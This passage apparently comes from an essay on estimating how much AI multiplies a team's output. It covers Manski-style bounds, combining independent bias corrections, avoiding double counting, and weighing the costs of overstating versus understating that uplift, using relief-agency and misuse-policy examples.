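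When several ranges must all contain the same true value, that value lies where they overlap. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put a survival rate at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the rate is the same for all three, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, would not change this result, so the most precise baseline is not necessarily the most useful. If two ranges don't overlap, at least one of them rests on a false assumption, and averaging them would hide this.

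### Multiplying corrections

In the relief example, corrections for the boundary, for quality and for changes since the old flood could all apply to one estimate because each dealt with a different error. Turner and colleagues sort errors into categories that they assume are independent and add them on a logarithmic scale, which is the same as multiplying factors. If b with the subscript j is the natural logarithm of the factor by which error j inflates the ratio, s is the uncertainty of the original logarithm, and s with the subscript j is the uncertainty of each correction, then

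$$\ln U_{\text{corrected}}=\ln U-\sum_j b_j,\qquad s_{\text{total}}^2=s^2+\sum_j s_j^2.$$

If two corrections are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.7 rather than 4, because both are unlikely to be at their worst at once. A bound in Manski's sense would still use 4, because it doesn't depend on how likely each error is.

The formula fails if two corrections remove the same error. The factor of 1.5 between the district office and today's unassisted teams already includes eight years of better software. An evaluator who also allowed for 3% progress a year would divide by another 1.27 and report a ratio of about 6 to 10 instead of 7.5 to 12.5. In the Medvi comparison, using value added and counting the medical providers both correct for the suppliers' work, so multiplying the two corrections would remove that work twice and lower the ratio to between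 1 and 1.7.

Different errors can also affect one another. In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a study of breastfeeding and asthma with several errors at once, including missing outcomes and inaccurate reports from parents. Correcting one error at a time left the estimate about 50% off or worse, while correcting them all jointly left it 5% off. The joint method was designed to remove the kinds of error in the simulation, so it may do less well in real cases. When they applied the same methods to real data, the methods gave nearly the same results.

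For organizations, errors in drawing the boundary and in choosing the output measure are the most likely to interact, so an evaluator who changes one needs to check the other. For example, if the evaluator removes the agency's drivers from the headcount, delivered lorry loads are no longer a fair measure of what the remaining staff produced.

Corrections usually make an estimate less certain. Turner and colleagues applied their method to eight studies of an injection that prevents a blood-group complication in pregnancy. Four assessors judged how far each fault in the studies might have distorted the results. The combined estimate moved by about 10%, but its variance almost tripled. If correcting several doubtful records makes a range much narrower, the evaluator has probably treated guesses as facts.

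### Which mistake costs more

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists harms from both overestimating and underestimating AI. People who overestimate it may deploy it hastily and rely on it too much, and trust may suffer. People who underestimate it may become complacent, invest too little in safety and miss useful applications.

Understating uplift seems worse than overstating it when the question is whether a few people could misuse AI to do what once required many. If a government believes that seizing power still takes 500 willing people when 20 would be enough, it may rely on refusals that no longer protect it. It may not be able to undo a resulting coup, whereas it can lift an unnecessary restriction the following year.

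But overstating uplift can also remove a safeguard. A relief agency that believed the ratio of 33 might dismiss most of its coordinators and be short of people in the next flood. A government might replace officials with AI sooner than it otherwise would, and lose people who could have refused an unlawful order. False alarms also make later warnings less convincing, and unnecessary restrictions do harm too. Manski quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on a similar choice in research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, where too many false positives lead to overregulation and too many false negatives to underregulation.

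Manski evaluates a mistaken choice by multiplying the probability of the mistake by the loss it causes. Suppose an unnecessary safeguard causes a loss of 1 unit and the lack of a necessary one causes a loss of 20. The safeguard is then worth having if the chance that uplift is high enough to require it exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Understating uplift is the more serious error in this example, as is probably usual for catastrophic misuse. For decisions about replacing staff, overstating uplift is usually worse.

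A strict statistical threshold mainly protects against overstating AI's effect. If the AI-assisted relief teams had produced only 1.5 times as much as the unassisted ones, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time. That result would miss the 0.5% threshold, but it would be a poor reason to assume AI adds nothing.

When a decision can be split between options and nobody can defend a probability, Manski suggests choosing the split that minimizes the largest possible loss compared with the best choice in hindsight (*minimax regret*). Suppose the agency could lose up to 10 units by keeping all its districts under large human staffs, and up to 30 by giving them all to small AI-assisted teams. Under this rule, the agency would give those teams 10/(10 + 30), or a quarter, of the districts.

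An evaluator shouldn't adjust the estimate for these consequences, because different readers will use it for different decisions. If the range is 5 to 21, someone planning against misuse can prepare for 21, while an agency deciding how many coordinators to keep can plan on 5.
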